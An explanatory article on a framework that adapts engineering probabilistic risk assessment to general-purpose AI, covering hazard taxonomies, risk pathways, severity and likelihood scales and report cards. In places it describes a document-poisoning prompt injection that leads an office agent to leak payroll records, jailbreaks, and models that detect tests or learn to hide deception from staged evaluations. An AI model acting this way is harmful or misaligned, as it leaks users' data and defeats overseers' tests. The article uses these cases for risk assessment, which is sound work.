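# Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment to Advanced AI: The Framework of Wisakanto and Colleagues

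## Why the authors adapted an engineering method to AI

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, set out a method for estimating how likely an AI system is to harm people, society or the biosphere, and how severe the harm would be. They adapted it from probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which engineers use to estimate the risk of accidents in nuclear plants, chemical plants and spacecraft. In a PRA, analysts trace the chains of events that could end in an accident and estimate the probability of each step. The adapted framework covers general-purpose AI systems, which can do many kinds of task, and is meant for the developers, outside evaluators and regulators who assess them. Assessors use it to write scenarios of harm, estimate the severity and likelihood of each, and summarize the results in a report card.

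The four authors are Anna Katariina Wisakanto, Joe Rogero, Avyay Casheekar and Richard Mallah. The work comes from the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), a research and policy think tank that Mallah founded and directs. Wisakanto led the research, according to her profile at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The workbook, a spreadsheet that implements the framework, came out before the paper. The release table on the project's website, PRA for AI, lists the first alpha version on 21 October 2024 and an update on 19 November. The preprint followed on 25 April 2025, and its third version on 2 July 2025.

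### How engineers assess risk

PRA starts from three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? What are the consequences? Slides from INL, the Idaho National Laboratory, credit the formal version to Kaplan and Garrick, who in 1981 defined risk as a set of triplets, each holding a scenario S, its probability P and its consequence C:

R = {⟨S₁, P₁, C₁⟩, ⟨S₂, P₂, C₂⟩, …}

An older definition of risk multiplies frequency by consequence to get one number, so a small loss every week can score the same as a disaster every few centuries. The triplets distinguish these cases by listing frequency and consequence separately.

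According to the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the first full-scope PRA was WASH-1400, a reactor safety study published in October 1975. The procedure in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* starts with the outcome to prevent, such as damage to the fuel in a reactor core. Analysts list the initiating events that could lead to that outcome, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and estimate how often each one happens. They then work out which further failures would have to follow each event to produce the outcome, multiply the probabilities along each sequence, and add the results for sequences with the same outcome.

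Analysts organise this work with two kinds of diagram, event trees and fault trees. An event tree, as the NRC's *Event tree* describes it, starts with an initiating event and branches on whether each safety system succeeds or fails, until every branch ends in safe recovery or core damage. A fault tree works backward from an unwanted result to the component failures and human errors that could produce it, joining them with AND where all must happen and OR where any one is enough.

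Here is an invented example. A vessel in a chemical plant overheats with a frequency of 1 in 100 per year. An automatic shutdown should then stop the reaction, but it fails 1 time in 100. If it fails, a relief valve should vent the pressure, but the valve fails 1 time in 10. The event tree has three endings. Out of 1,000 overheatings, the shutdown works in 990, the valve saves the vessel in 9, and the vessel bursts in 1. The frequency of a burst is therefore

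1/100 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/100,000 per year.

A fault tree can give the probability that the shutdown fails. Suppose it fails if its sensor fails (4 in 1,000), its controller fails (1 in 1,000), or its feed valve sticks (5 in 1,000). Because any one of these is enough and each is unlikely, the probability that the shutdown fails is about the sum of the three, or 10 in 1,000.

The answer of 1 in 100,000 holds only if the two safeguards fail independently. The last number in the multiplication should be the chance that the relief valve fails *given that the shutdown has already failed*. If both run off the same power supply, and whatever stops the shutdown also stops the valve, that chance is 1 and the frequency of the vessel bursting is ten times higher, at 1 in 10,000 per year. Engineers call this common-cause failure. The NRC has found that a raised potential for common-cause failure is often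 a substantial part of the risk from a deficiency at a plant. The risk analyst Paté-Cornell counts dependencies among the main reasons to use numbers, since purely verbal risk analysis does not treat them systematically.

### What breaks when the system is an AI

Much of the vocabulary of probabilistic risk assessment carries over easily to AI, though the arithmetic carries over less well. In PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*, the counterparts of a broken pipe include a hostile user who jailbreaks a model (gets it past its safety training), fine-tuning that changes how a model behaves, a mistake about important information, and a sudden jump in capabilities.

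Part of the difficulty is that a neural network cannot be divided into components the way a plant can. According to the NRC's *Fault tree*, analysts develop a fault tree down to the level where data exist on how often each component or operator action fails. A neural network has no such level, because it consists of a very large number of numerical weights that training has adjusted together, and nobody has a failure rate for a weight or a layer as a manufacturer has for a valve.

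AI also has little failure data. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), an essay by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts the years or decades of failure data in industry with the benchmarks that AI laboratories have. Wisakanto and colleagues add that past failures may be a poor guide to a system with new capabilities. This point is in tension with their recommendation of PRA for its record in fields where historical data are scarce. Reactor meltdowns are rare, but pumps and valves fail often enough for engineers to measure their failure rates, and a nuclear PRA uses those rates to estimate the probability of a meltdown. For AI, data are scarce on both component failures and the rare events they could cause.

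This opens the framework to an objection about probability itself. In a May 2026 report, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a six-sided die with three faces visible, one of them marked with a star. Someone asked for the probability of a star might say 1/3, the share among the visible faces. Asked how confident they are that a star will come up, they might say 1/6, since only one face is known to have one. Asked whether a star *could* come up, they might say 4/6, because the three hidden faces may all have stars. CSET argues that most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance of this kind, and that probability is not always the best tool for it. Wisakanto and colleagues respond to ignorance with broad probability bands and a written record of every assumption. That is reasonable as long as people read the record, because the band alone doesn't show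 whether an estimate rests on measurements or on a guess.

The analogy with engineering is probably weakest where an AI system might look for a way around its safeguards, since a pump does not look for a way around its relief valve. The authors point out that AI systems can actively exploit vulnerabilities, and that capabilities can combine into behaviour nobody designed. This particularly threatens the assumption that safeguards fail independently. If a model can tell when it is being tested, every safeguard that depends on test results weakens at once, just as two safeguards that share a power supply do when it fails. The essay that MIRI published adds the engineer's distinction between evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, and hidden ones, such as a flat spare in the boot. Developers use staged temptations to catch a model deceiving them. If they then train the model to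 pass those tests, they may turn an evident failure into a hidden one by teaching the model to hide its deception.

Finally, the authors expect harm from AI to spread through institutions, markets and public trust, and to change those systems as it spreads. A rocket can fail catastrophically, but within limits that engineers understand. Nuclear engineers face a problem closer to that of AI, and they split a plant's PRA into three levels: damage to the core, release of radioactive material, and effects on health and the economy. Uncertainty is smallest at the first level, where the protective systems are well understood, and largest at the third, where the effects depend on conditions as variable as the wind. For AI, the authors expect both ends of the chain to be difficult, because the inside of the model is hard to interpret and the spread of harm through society is hard to model. They expect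 the middle, where a system meets its immediate surroundings, to be easier to follow.

### The case against relying on one method

Wisakanto and colleagues' second motive was dissatisfaction with existing ways of judging AI systems. They reviewed six: benchmarks, evaluations, red teaming, company safety frameworks, safety cases and audits.

Benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), evaluations (tests for dangerous abilities, including trials of how much an AI helps a person with a harmful task) and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) set only a lower bound on what a model can do. Getting a model to write working malware proves that it can, but if a tester fails, the model may lack the ability or the tester may not have found the right prompt, and the authors expect the latter to be common. They also object that many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability,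 that models reach top scores on new tests within months, that evaluators choose a limited list of harms in advance, and that red teams report vulnerabilities without saying how likely they are to be exploited or how much damage that would do. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), writing from the tradition of safety-critical computing in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, likewise hold that testing alone is not enough for assurance.

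The authors use test results as evidence, but they object to risk assessments that stop at testing. In the framework, if tests convincingly show that a system lacks an ability, assessors have reason to assign a low likelihood to every scenario that requires it.

AI developers use company safety frameworks, often called responsible scaling policies, to say what they will do as their models become more dangerous. The authors find the risk categories in these policies too coarse and the range of threats too narrow, with most of the emphasis on misuse and a few technical abilities and little on interactions between systems. They add that the policies make further scaling the default, lack numerical thresholds, and usually leave the company to evaluate itself. Audits are also limited, because internal auditors are not independent and external ones often lack enough access to the system.

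A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The authors object that people who need the argument to succeed may define the setting too narrowly and leave out risks. They also object that one weak step can invalidate the whole case.

The second objection is less damaging than it looks. The claims in a safety case are set out separately, so critics can find and challenge a weak link that might otherwise go unstated. The MIRI essayist expects experts in any mature industry to "make and defend key load-bearing assumptions." PRA has weak links too, and in the invented plant, one wrong assumption about a power supply changed the answer by a factor of ten. PRA's advantage is that such an error changes a number, whereas in a safety case it can invalidate the conclusion. The objection about scope seems stronger, but an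 assessor under pressure could also draw convenient boundaries for a PRA. Wisakanto and colleagues treat the two methods as complementary, using PRA to estimate how risky a system is and a safety case to argue why it is acceptable.

Wisakanto and colleagues are most concerned that nobody connects the separate assessments of a model. A benchmark score, a red-team report and an audit may all cover the same model, yet none of them shows how a capability could lead to harm in the world.

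The complaint about companies grading themselves had weakened somewhat by December 2025, when the MIRI essay described an ecosystem of third-party evaluators working on tests for new models. The complaint about missing numbers has an answer in at least one field. Researchers have built nine probabilistic models of AI-assisted cyber attacks, which multiply the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage from each success. They used expert judgment to connect those quantities to benchmark scores, and had not checked the models against real incidents when they presented them.

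In early 2026, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues found in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the use of established risk methods on the most capable AI systems "remains comparatively limited", and that emerging safety practices often fit poorly with those methods. Wisakanto and Mallah are among the paper's 29 authors, so it does not independently confirm the framework's premise. The MIRI essayist, writing a few months earlier, knew of no major AI laboratory that had published a concrete estimate of its residual risk, the risk left after safeguards.

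### Breadth before precision

Because assessors have limited time, they can study one threat closely or many threats roughly. Wisakanto and colleagues chose to cover many, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to "an excellent answer to the wrong question." They use a taxonomy of an AI system's features to sample hazards widely, and they accept that the analysis of any single pathway will be less detailed than a specialist's.

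Modeling individual scenarios in detail is slow and expensive. For the cyber models, eliciting expert estimates for just one of the nine scenarios took eight weeks and $10,000. At that rate, a hundred scenarios done one after another would take about fifteen years and a million dollars, and the AI system being assessed would be out of use long before then. This narrow approach also leaves out risks that nobody thought to list. The authors suspect that the largest risks may be among these, namely harms that build up slowly across society or arise only when several capabilities combine.

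Still, rough estimates must be accurate enough to put the risks in approximately the right order. If the error on each estimate is larger than the differences between the risks, a broad scan can lead assessors to focus on the wrong risks, just as a narrow one can.

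## How assessors turn an AI system into written harm scenarios

Assessors estimate only the risks they have written down, so they do much of their work before scoring anything. They decide how thorough to be, record what they are assessing, search the system for hazards, and write out the most serious hazards as scenarios.

### Fixing the scope

Assessors first choose an Assessment Maturity Level (AML), a three-digit code for the depth and breadth of the work.

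| Digit | What it sets | Values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | Level of detail | 0: broad groups of features; 1: groups, after considering the features inside each; 2: every feature separately |
| Second | Combinations | 1: one at a time; 2: also in pairs |
| Third | Spread of risk | 0: no propagation operators; 1: propagation operators (named ways in which a risk spreads or grows) |

AML-221, the deepest level, therefore covers every feature, alone and in pairs, with propagation operators. AML-008, the shallowest, is an exception and covers only a "focused range" of the system. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend AML-120 for standard assessments and call it the most efficient level, though their paper does not compare the resources each level requires or the results it produces.

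Assessors then fill in a log with the system's name and exact version, the date, the team members and their level of access, which can range from sending prompts to inspecting the model's weights. They also record the period that every likelihood will cover, such as one year or five. They define a "generational scope", which can be a single build or a whole product line, including future versions. Finally, they list their assumptions about the system's uses, safeguards and connections to other software.

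Suppose a company is assessing an AI agent that answers staff questions from a store of documents and can send email. The log records that the agent can email only colleagues. If an administrator later lets it email outsiders, anyone who reads the log can see that the assessment no longer covers the system in use.

### Sixty-one aspects

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that classical PRA assumes analysts can broadly identify in advance the ways a system might fail. For AI, a common substitute is a list of familiar threats. Wisakanto and colleagues start instead from what they call aspects, which are features of the system and of the world it affects. They sort these into four categories, and PRA for AI's *A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification* has the full list.

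| Category | Groups | Aspects | Example of an aspect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities: what the system can do | 5 | 32 | Deductive reasoning |
| Domain knowledge: expertise that could enable harm | 1 | 5 | Life and environmental sciences |
| Affordances: what the system can access or act through | 1 | 6 | Tool accessibility |
| Impact domains: where harm lands | 3 | 18 | Collective psychology and epistemics |
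| Total | 10 | 61 | |

The five capability groups are reasoning, agency, general knowledge structure, environment interaction and richness of engagement. The three groups of impact domains are individuals, society and the biosphere.

Below the aspects come two finer levels, hazard clusters and individual hazards. Wisakanto and colleagues derived the upper levels from basic ideas about how any agent perceives, processes and acts on its surroundings. They aim for broad coverage there but do not claim it for the lower levels, where the entries are only illustrations and assessors must add hazards that fit their own system. One source of ideas is MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques that computer attackers use. From its entry on phishing, an assessor might derive a hazard in which an AI writes deceptive messages tailored to each victim, and file it under knowledge of psychology. The PRA for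 AI roadmap scheduled the lower levels for version 0.9.2-alpha of the workbook, expected in June 2025, so users of the November 2024 release have to do more of this work themselves.

The search takes much longer when assessors study aspects in pairs. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs among n items, so ten groups make 45 pairs and 61 aspects make 1,830. If each pair takes ten minutes, assessors would need about a working day for the groups and 305 hours, or nearly eight working weeks, for the aspects.

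This arithmetic is probably the best argument for AML-120. Assessors at that level look at the aspects inside each group, but they score and pair only the groups, and they leave out propagation operators. They still consider combinations, which assessors at AML-110 would skip, but they don't have to work through the 1,830 pairs of AML-220.

Working with groups loses some detail. All five areas of dangerous knowledge belong to one group, so hacking and biology share one line in the results. Pairing different groups also leaves out combinations within a group, such as knowledge of software with knowledge of biology. There are 161 such pairs among the 61 aspects, and a team working at AML-120 has to notice the important ones while considering each group.

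Jackson and colleagues, who include Wisakanto, describe the taxonomy as an index to the whole space of hazards rather than a set of scenarios chosen in advance. They still list coverage of that space among the field's open questions, and they think current methods cannot handle all the variables and interactions involved. Assessors can use the index to spot a whole area they have ignored, but not to confirm that they have found the worst hazard in an area they examined.

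### Searching each aspect

For each aspect, assessors begin with bottleneck analysis. They imagine the aspect at the highest level it could plausibly reach in this system, hold all the others fixed, and ask what new harm becomes possible. They do this because one missing ability may be all that prevents a harm.

To help with this, the framework includes tables that divide an aspect into nine levels. One covers "world model richness", or how well a system can represent and predict the world. At level 5, a system can reason about hypotheticals and long-term effects. At level 6, it can also model how other agents see the world and what they might do. If the office agent is at level 5, assessors ask whether it could reach level 6 within the scope recorded in the log, and what it could then do with the knowledge and email access it already has. The agent might, for instance, tailor a false message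 to what a particular employee believes.

The top of the scale is less helpful. Level 8 extends the world model to "transcendent or alternate planes of existence", and it is hard to imagine a test for whether a system has reached that level.

Assessors can treat an impact domain as the bottleneck too. If people became worse at telling true reports from false ones, an AI system that causes little trouble today might do serious damage without becoming more capable.

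Competence-incompetence analysis is meant to keep assessors from looking only for malfunctions. A competence hazard arises when a system succeeds at something people don't want, and an incompetence hazard when it fails at something they do want. For the reasoning group, the workbook's examples of severe harm include a system whose planning ability helps someone attack critical infrastructure, and a system whose flawed grasp of cause and effect leads to disastrous decisions at a nuclear power plant. Standard measures such as accuracy detect incompetence fairly well. Wisakanto and colleagues expect competence to cause the larger harms, which are harder to test for because nobody can specify every harmful success in advance. A system can also combine the two, for example by efficiently carrying out a dangerous plan because it plans well but misunderstands side effects and safety rules.

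In bottleneck analysis, assessors change one aspect at a time, but a new model often improves on its predecessor in many ways at once. Aspect interaction analysis partly makes up for this by having assessors ask whether two aspects together open a new route to harm, make an existing one worse, or change its nature. The main example needs three aspects: advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity, and privileged access to a computer system. Together these could allow sophisticated attack planning that no two of them would make possible.

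A search through pairs could miss this case. An assessor who pairs reasoning with cybersecurity knowledge should still find the threat if the system already has privileged access, because that access is part of the fixed background. But if all three are only possibilities, no pair will reveal it. Ten groups make 120 sets of three, and 61 aspects make 35,990, so Wisakanto and colleagues advise looking for such combinations in catalogues of known and imagined threats instead of going through every set.

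### From an aspect to a harm

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues found in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) that published AI risk scenarios tend to stay within one field, such as cyber attacks, and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm. Wisakanto and colleagues address this with the risk pathway, a causal chain with six elements. They illustrate it with a failure from a Microsoft white paper on AI agents, in which someone poisons the documents an agent relies on. The office agent would be a typical target.

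1. The **source aspect** is the feature of the system where the pathway starts. Here it is autonomous data management, specifically the agent's ability to take outside documents into its knowledge base.
2. The **source aspect-adjacent hazard** is the danger that follows closely from that feature. An attacker could supply a document containing false information or hidden instructions.
3. An **intermediate step** is a state the risk passes through on its way to causing harm. The agent processes the document and adds it to the knowledge base. Longer pathways have several such steps.
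4. A **propagation operator** is the mechanism that carries the risk onward or changes it. During a routine query the agent retrieves the corrupted material, which prompts it to do something its user never asked for.
5. The **terminal aspect-adjacent hazard** is the last event before the harm. The agent forwards sensitive data to someone with no right to see it.
6. The **terminal aspect** is the impact domain where the harm lands, in this case the privacy and security of individuals. The harm itself is a breach of confidentiality.

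The fourth element is the least clear because Wisakanto and colleagues describe an event, the retrieval of the document, without naming an operator from their list. The closest match is probably "adversarial exploitation", their term for harm that occurs when someone crafts inputs to exploit a system's lack of robustness.

Assessors can build a pathway from either end. Working forward, often with an event tree, they start from the agent's ability to take in documents and ask what could follow. This might lead them to the data leak, but also to a different harm, such as staff acting on false safety information. Working backward, often with a fault tree, they start from the leak and ask what it requires. The agent would need access to sensitive data, a way to send it out, and something that prompts it to do so, such as a poisoned document or perhaps a malicious email. The backward search can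 reveal causes that the forward search missed.

A pathway is still too abstract for assessors to estimate its severity and likelihood. "A breach of confidentiality" could mean a leak of one address or of a whole country's medical records. Assessors therefore write the pathway out as a scenario, with a specific starting event, the steps that follow and the resulting harm. In one possible scenario for the office agent, a former contractor plants the document, the agent sends out the payroll records of 4,000 employees, and criminals use those records for fraud.

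Pathways can be useful without the scoring. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adopts the definition of risk pathway modeling and uses flowcharts to trace AI capabilities to concrete harms, but does not quantify the risks.

### How a risk spreads

The data leak ends quickly, but other harms build up as institutions come to depend on a system. For these, Wisakanto and colleagues list 26 propagation operators in seven categories: aggregates, periodic, deviated outputs, alignment modification, distributive, information asymmetry, and sociotechnical diffusion. At AMLs ending in 1, assessors check each scenario against the list and write a new scenario wherever an operator would make the harm larger or different.

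Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI system that makes biased diagnoses. In the first stage, *skew*, the system's errors fall more heavily on one group of patients. In *accrual*, small harms add up as doctors use the system on more people. In *correlation*, other providers adopt similar models, which put the same patients at a disadvantage everywhere. In *entrainment*, the last stage before the public's health suffers, medical practice adapts to the system and comes to rely on it.

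Checking for correlated failures may be the most important step. A patient at a clinic that uses a biased system can get a second opinion elsewhere, but if the other clinics use similar models, that opinion is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. This is a form of common-cause failure, and an assessor who examined only the system's error rate at one clinic would miss it.

Wisakanto and colleagues use their own terms loosely, however. In the table of operators, *accumulation* means that small harms add up, while *accrual* means that an unlikely event becomes fairly likely over time. For example, an event with a 1 in 1,000 chance each month has about a 6% chance of happening within five years. The two need different calculations, because the harm grows in the first and the probability grows in the second. The list also mixes ways of spreading, such as correlation, with causes such as malfunction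 and kinds of impact such as economic effects. It seems useful for prompting ideas, but two assessors could easily label the same step differently.

### Where the search can go wrong

Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may anchor on the categories and examples in front of them and overlook stranger risks. A reader could suspect this if the scenarios in a log closely resembled the workbook's examples or all fell within its supplied hazards. Their remedy is to draw on outside catalogues, subject experts, people with a stake in the system, and ideas that a language model generates and humans select. That should help, but when assessors have more possible pathways than they can analyse, they are to pick the most severe ones with the help of comparable cases and "prominent threat models", which favours familiar dangers even after a wide search. One way to measure the problem would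 be to give two teams the same system, but only one of them the examples. Wisakanto and colleagues say the workbook could support studies of how well assessments cover hazards.

Overlapping categories create a different problem, since one scenario can appear in several places. An assessor might file the poisoned document under autonomous data management, the cybersecurity of the system, or individual privacy. If a team enters it in all three, the workbook's count of scenarios rises by three for a single threat, and three groups may show a high risk for the same reason. Wisakanto and colleagues allow the overlap on purpose, because strict boundaries would make it easier to miss risks that cross them. That is sensible when searching for risks, but it makes the count a poor measure of how many separate dangers a system poses, and they describe no step for merging duplicates.

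The framework has no fixed rule for when assessors have searched an aspect enough. Wisakanto and colleagues hold that how much searching is enough depends on the aspect, the purpose of the assessment and the information available, and they require assessors to write down their reasons before moving on. A reviewer can then challenge a weak explanation, though two careful teams may still stop at very different points. A team that stops early will tend to make the system look safer than a more thorough team would, because the report card shows only the highest Risk Level found in each group, and another scenario can raise that level but never lower it.

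## How scenarios are scored and combined into a report card

Assessors give each finished scenario two scores, a Harm Severity Level (HSL) for how bad the outcome would be and a Likelihood Level (LL) for how probable it is within the assessment period. The workbook looks up the pair in a table to get a Risk Level (RL) from 0 to 9, and the highest Risk Levels go on the report card.

### Severity

| Level | Name | Deaths, at least | Examples |
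| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HSL-1 | Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | A bad multi-car crash; a $20 million theft |
| HSL-2 | Tragic | 20 | A plane crash; a $500 million scam |
| HSL-3 | Severe | 700 | The 9/11 attacks; Hurricane Katrina |
| HSL-4 | Devastating | 40,000 | The Iraq War; Brexit |
| HSL-5 | Extreme | 3.5 million | The Second World War; a pandemic worse than Covid-19 |
| HSL-6 | Globally catastrophic | 500 million | A third world war; an Ebola pandemic with a long incubation period |

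Wisakanto and colleagues got the death thresholds by multiplying consecutive Fibonacci numbers, a series in which each number is the sum of the two before it. They start from the eighth number, 21, which they round to 20 for the floor of HSL-2. The other floors are rounded versions of these products:

- 21 × 34 = 714
- 714 × 55 = 39,270
- 39,270 × 89 = 3,495,030
- 3,495,030 × 144 = 503,284,320

Each band is therefore wider than the one below it. The most deadly outcome in HSL-2 kills about 35 times as many people as the least deadly, and in HSL-5 the ratio is about 143. Wisakanto and colleagues wanted a steep series because harm from AI can cascade through society, from a local incident to a global threat. They chose the starting point to give bands of a practical size, so the exact numbers have no deeper basis.

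Many harms kill nobody, so assessors can also score severity by money, jobs, geopolitics, the economy, the environment or social disorder. Some of these scales use verbal descriptions, with significant riots in several cities counting as HSL-2 and martial law as HSL-3. For money and jobs, Wisakanto and colleagues converted the death thresholds. The first three levels imply that one death is equivalent to $10 million of damage, or to about 300 people out of work for a year or more. Relying on the Risk Level of a purely financial harm therefore means accepting that one death is equivalent to $10 million of damage.

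Three of the converted figures do not match the rate. HSL-4 starts at $40 billion, but the rate would give $400 billion. HSL-6 starts at $400 trillion instead of $5,000 trillion, which may be deliberate, since $5,000 trillion is far more than all the wealth in the world. HSL-5 starts at 15,000 lost jobs instead of about a billion, which is fewer than the 12 million for HSL-4. The HSL-4 dollar figure and the HSL-5 job figure may be misprints, and assessors should check them against the workbook before using them.

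To place a scenario in a band, assessors can draw on similar past events, simulations, the number of users, or a rough calculation. In the leak of 4,000 payroll records from the office agent, for example, criminals would have to steal an average of $2,500 from each employee for the loss to reach even HSL-1.

### Likelihood and the Risk Level table

The table below gives the odds for each Likelihood Level, followed by the Risk Level for each combination with severity.

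| Level | Chance within the period | HSL-1 | HSL-2 | HSL-3 | HSL-4 | HSL-5 | HSL-6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LL-8 | 1 in 10 or higher | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| LL-7 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| LL-6 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| LL-5 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
| LL-4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
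| LL-3 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| LL-2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| LL-1 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| LL-0 | 1 in a trillion or lower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No likelihood level covers chances between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion. An assessor who puts a global catastrophe at 1 in a billion has to round up to LL-1, which gives RL 6, or down to LL-0, which gives RL 0. Few people could defend such a small estimate directly, but multiplying the chances of each step in a scenario can easily produce one. For example, nine steps with a 1 in 10 chance each give 1 in a billion.

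The framework lists familiar events for each level to help assessors judge small probabilities, but several are at the wrong level. Rolling a double six three times in a row is listed at LL-6, but its probability of 1 in 46,656 belongs at LL-4. Two poker hands are swapped: four of a kind (about 1 in 4,200) should be at LL-5 and a straight flush (about 1 in 72,000) at LL-4. Seven heads in a row, at 1 in 128, falls just outside LL-7. Assessors who work from the odds will avoid these mistakes, but someone who judges a scenario to be about as likely as the dice example would score it two levels too high.

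### Scoring one scenario

Estimating the probability of a whole story is hard, so assessors estimate each step, given that the earlier steps have happened, and multiply. Wisakanto and colleagues give this simplified form:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose a large bank uses the office agent, gives it access to payment credentials and lets it email outsiders. Here are invented estimates for one year:

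- The chance that someone plants a poisoned document is 0.25.
- If so, the chance that the agent acts on it and sends out the credentials is 0.3.
- If so, the chance that thieves cause a loss of at least $7 billion is 0.05.

The product is 0.00375, or about 1 in 270, which is LL-6. A loss of $7 billion is HSL-3, so the scenario scores RL 5.

The middle number could come from a test. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a red team that gets past a safety filter in 30% of attempts. They recommend that assessors consider how closely the test matches the scenario, then treat the figure as partial evidence.

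Assessors can also record several outcomes of the same scenario. If the leak had a 0.5 chance of costing at least $10 million, that outcome would have a probability of 0.0375. It would be rated LL-7 and HSL-1, which gives RL 4, so the rarer and larger loss determines the score.

The estimate of 0.3 covers one retrieval of the document, but the agent may retrieve it many times in a year, and assessors have to allow for that. With ten independent retrievals, the chance that the agent acts on the document at least once is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.97. The product rises to 0.012, which is LL-7, and the scenario's score rises from RL 5 to RL 6. But the retrievals may not be independent, because the same model reads the same document each time. If the wording either always works or never works, ten retrievals are no more dangerous than one and the score stays at RL 5.

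Often an assessor can only place a step's probability within a band. Another scenario might have an outcome at HSL-5 and three steps with probabilities of 0.1 to 1, 0.01 to 0.1, and 0.1 to 1. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.0001, and multiplying the high ends gives 0.1. The scenario could therefore be at LL-5, LL-6 or LL-7, which means RL 6, 7 or 8. Each additional step known only to within a factor of ten makes the range ten times wider.

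The framework uses broad bands so that assessors do not have to work out a separate uncertainty figure for each estimate, and it leaves error bars to future research. This is sensible when the uncertainty fits inside one band. Here it covers three, and the assessor still has to enter one level, but can record in the entry log that the other two were possible.

### From scores to a report card

The report card has a line for each of the ten aspect groups, showing the highest Risk Level among that group's scenarios. Separate columns show the results for single aspects and for pairs, each with and without propagation operators. If the knowledge group scores 4 alone and 7 in pairs, readers can see that the main danger comes from combining that knowledge with another aspect. The card also shows the highest Risk Level in the whole assessment.

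Wisakanto and colleagues take the maximum because an average would hide the worst risks. If one scenario in a group scored 8 and nine others scored 2, the average would be 2.6, and adding more scenarios that scored 2 would lower it further.

Wisakanto and colleagues apply similar reasoning to disagreements within a team. The assessors first make their estimates independently. If the estimates differ significantly, the assessors compare their assumptions and may revise their numbers, a procedure adapted from the Delphi technique for eliciting expert judgment. They do not have to agree, and the team then adopts the highest estimate that is still well justified, to avoid underestimating the risk.

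Larger teams will therefore tend to produce higher scores, since each extra assessor adds another chance of a high estimate. Teams also need to keep each assessor's severity and likelihood estimates together. Suppose one assessor expects an HSL-5 outcome at LL-4 and another expects an HSL-3 outcome at LL-7. Both pairs give RL 6, but combining the higher severity with the higher likelihood gives RL 8, which is higher than either assessor's estimate.

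The workbook also produces a Tallied Risk Matrix, which counts the scenarios at each combination of severity and likelihood, and a Risk Assessment Output Log, which is a dated copy of every completed scenario with the reasons for its scores. PRA for AI tells users to always review both alongside the report card.

Assessors can also regroup the scenarios by the kind of damage they do to society, which Wisakanto and colleagues call focused aggregation. The six default categories cover breakdowns in social trust, the economy, essential infrastructure, government, the natural environment and public health. The report card shows the results in a table and a radar chart. A finance ministry could use them to look up economic risk without knowing which of the system's capabilities it comes from. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that the sorting depends heavily on the assessors' judgment. The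 default categories also suit large harms better than small ones. The payroll leak, for example, fits none of the six well, but whoever commissions the assessment can define others.

### What the maximum leaves out

The maximum is a poor measure of a system's total risk. If assessors find ten independent scenarios, each with a 5% chance of an HSL-4 outcome, then each is at LL-7 and scores RL 7, so the card shows 7. But the chance of at least one such outcome is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A single scenario with that probability would be at LL-8 and score RL 8.

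Taking the maximum departs from nuclear practice, in which analysts add up the sequences that lead to the same outcome. Wisakanto and colleagues say the framework estimates a system's "total quantified risk", but a maximum does not add the risks of different scenarios together.

The Tallied Risk Matrix helps because readers can see that a cell contains ten scenarios, but they cannot simply add the probabilities. If each scenario has a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening ranges from 5%, if all ten depend on the same cause and would happen together, to 50%, if no two can happen in the same period. Readers would have to check the log to see which case is closer and to remove any duplicates.

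The rule also makes the score depend on how finely assessors divide their scenarios. One team might write a single broad scenario in which criminals abuse the agent's access to email, while another writes ten narrow ones, each with a particular criminal and method. The second team's report card may show a lower Risk Level, even though that team examined the same danger in more detail.

Writing more scenarios tends to raise the maximum score, and can do so substantially. Suppose two systems are equally dangerous, and 1 in 50 of the scenarios that assessors might write for either would score RL 8 or more. A team that writes 20 scenarios has a 33% chance of finding at least one, while a team that writes 100 has an 87% chance.

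Wisakanto and colleagues want people to use the framework to compare systems and to follow one system through successive versions. These comparisons require assessments with the same settings and similar search effort. The workbook generates a code such as AML-120-v0.9.1-alpha-T, which records the depth of the assessment, the version of the protocol and whether a team did the work, but not how long the search took. The number of scenarios in the tallied matrix is a rough guide to search effort. The assessment periods must also match, because a 3% chance each year is LL-7 over one year but adds up to about 14% over five years, which is LL-8.

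### Objections to risk matrices

A risk matrix is a table that turns severity and likelihood into a rating. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed that these tables can give the same rating to very different risks and a higher rating to the smaller of two risks. A matrix can even lead to worse decisions than choosing at random when severe events tend to be rare and mild ones common, which may well be true of harms from AI.

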